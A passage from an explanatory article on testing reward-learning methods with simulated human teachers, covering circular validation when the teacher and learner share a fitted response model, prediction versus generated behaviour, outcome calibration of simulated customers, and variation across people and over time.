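Another experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. With chance involved, a decision and its outcome can differ in quality. For example, buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A question intended to make people judge the expected outcome made them judge the decisions instead, so a researcher can't assume that a new wording has its intended effect.

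Training people to use summed reward made their answers fit the learner's model better, but the learned rewards were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model's trouble with clips of equal length, which had also affected the earlier study. Untrained people often prefer a path that approaches the destination even if it earns no more points than the alternative. This preference breaks the model's assumption but probably also steers the learned reward towards the destination, and training removes it.

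If training worked reliably, a matched teacher would be a better stand-in for trained people. Researchers would still have to measure how closely those people followed the model. They would also have to check that the training carries over to rewards people haven't been taught, because participants learned the points for the second game too.

### How the circularity returns

If a researcher uses human answers only to set β, the simulated teacher still follows the learner's own response rule, so the test still depends on the learner's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in effect estimated β when they rescaled the taught reward so that each model predicted the answers as well as possible. This worked for their purpose of comparing groups of people fairly.

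Suppose a researcher teaches the weights 1 for speed and 2 for clearance to people who overlook clearance half the time. Half of the questions concern only speed and half only clearance. The best-fitting β is about 0.53. A simulated teacher with this β picks the faster clip 63% of the time and the clip with more clearance 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry learner then infers weights of 0.53 and 1.05 from the teacher's answers. Clearance still counts twice as much as speed, so the simulated test succeeds. With the real people, the same learner would rank speed above clearance. The simulated test would not reveal this error, even though the researcher could truthfully report that the teacher's reliability was fitted to human data.

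A more flexible response model avoids this mistake, but the test becomes circular again if the learner uses the same fitted model, as it did at α = 1 in the Lunar Lander experiment. The simulated teacher and the learner then share any error in the fit, so the test does not reveal it.

In the earlier example, people value clearance at 1.5 although the researcher taught them 2. The researcher fits a model in which people overlook clearance half the time, then uses it for both the simulated teacher and the learner. In simulation, the learner recovers the weight of 2 exactly, so the test shows no error. When it learns from the real people, it also infers 2, which is 0.5 too high.

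Fitting the teacher to one half of the participants and the learner's model to the other half would remove some of the overlap. The two halves would no longer share accidents of sampling, such as one very careless person, but both would still contain people who had half accepted the lesson, so the error of 0.5 would remain. To avoid sharing that error, a researcher would need a second source of evidence about what people want, such as a different way of teaching the reward. To count as held out, a fitted teacher must therefore also be based on answers that nobody used to develop the learner.

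### Predicting answers and behaving like a person

A response model can predict each answer well and still be a poor substitute for the person who gave it. For example, a person might choose the left of two slot machines 50 times, notice that the right one now pays better, and then choose the right one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right. It misses only the switch, which is the one interesting choice. If the model generates its own choices, each repeating its last, it never switches.

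Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to explain why they tested Centaur in both ways. Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on human data from 160 experiments and proposed as a simulated participant. Namazova's team first gave it a real sequence of choices and scored its prediction of the next one, then let it make every choice itself.

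In a game with two options, the researchers swapped the better and worse options halfway through. The larger version of Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama 3.1, the language model Binz's team built it from, but adapted less when it played by itself. In some runs it kept choosing the same option after the swap. In another game, it predicted people's choices about as well as a standard psychological learning model. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test outside its training, it did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and play.

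The first game provides weaker evidence than the other two, which tested predictions against human data. In the first game, the choices to be predicted came from a program that followed a textbook learning rule. One of the competing models used the same rule, so the comparison with that model was a matched test.

The difference between prediction and behaviour matters less for some simulated teachers than for others. If every answer is independent of earlier ones, a teacher with the right probability for each question behaves correctly over a whole session. But in a demonstration, each action changes the situation for the next one. A clone that makes a small steering error in Lunar Lander can end up in a position that no player reached, where it has no data to guide it. Comparisons can cause this problem indirectly, when the teacher's answers shape the robot's training and the robot then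 produces clips unlike any that the participants judged.

A simulated teacher can also behave convincingly like a human and still lead to the wrong test result. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) studies programs that play customers to test AI agents for airlines and shops. The paper distinguishes resemblance to human conversation from "outcome calibration", meaning whether an agent succeeds and fails with the simulated customer as it does with real ones. In 483 conversations with people, the agent succeeded 61% of the time.

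PPol, an existing method, writes detailed personas for simulated customers. With GPT 5.4 Mini playing the customer, these personas made the conversations much harder for a language-model judge to distinguish from real ones. But the agent's success rate then differed from its rate with human customers by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 points when the same model played the customer without a persona. Personas can make a simulated customer sound more human while also changing how difficult or cooperative the customer is.

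Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, learns personas from recorded conversations. When it sampled new personas, the success rate was off by 32, 10 and 12 points with three different language models, compared with 21, 9 and 21 points with no persona. CUE was therefore worse than no persona with the first model, about the same with the second and clearly better with the third.

They also simulated particular customers, using a persona drawn from each person's finished conversation. This test is less independent because the persona could contain hints of the outcome it is supposed to reproduce. The researchers trained the system to suppress such information but say they can't guarantee its removal.

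The equivalent of outcome calibration for a fitted robot teacher would be to train some robots with the teacher and others with people, then compare the robots. Metcalf and colleagues did this for the oracle teacher. Ideally, a researcher would repeat the comparison with several learning methods to check their ranking as well. Kantharuban and Mueller did not test this for their simulated customers either.

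### People who differ and change

Even a carefully fitted model describes only the people, tasks and period that its data cover. Lindner and El-Assady argue that human models should be personal, contextual and dynamic. They suggest, for instance, that conscientious people may judge a robot differently from other people, that a doctor may examine an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and that people's knowledge and energy change as they interact with a system. Their position paper lists research questions and does not include a model or an experiment.

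A simulated teacher fitted to pooled human answers can match the group's average and still mispredict what a robot would learn from each person. Suppose half of a group always overlooks clearance and the other half never does. Together they pick the clip with more clearance 69% of the time, the same rate as a group in which everyone overlooks it half the time. A Bradley-Terry learner would infer a clearance weight of 0.80 from a teacher fitted to the pooled answers. If real people taught it one at a time, it would infer a weight of 2 from half of them and 0 from the others. Hong and colleagues' clone could have this problem because it pools ten players.

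Fitting a separate model to each person solves this but requires many answers from each of them. After 25 clearance questions, the estimate of how often a person overlooks clearance is typically wrong by about 24 percentage points. Reducing this error to 5 points would take nearly 600 questions, far more than the 50 that each participant answered in the training experiments. A compromise is to fit one model to the whole group and let each person's habits vary around the group average, so that the estimates for people with few answers also use the rest of the group's answers. The researcher can then simulate new people by drawing their habits from the fitted distribution.

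Shah and colleagues assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but called this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks. A teacher fitted to a delivery game may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge a robot arm near a full cup. To check, a researcher would have to fit the teacher on one task and test its predictions on another.

Researchers can check for changes over time with data that most studies already have, by fitting the response model to the first half of each session and predicting the second half. If the predictions get worse, people have become tired or learned something, or the clips have changed. Repeating a few early questions at the end would help separate these causes, because their clips stay the same. These checks cover only an hour or so, while a household robot might learn from the same person for years.
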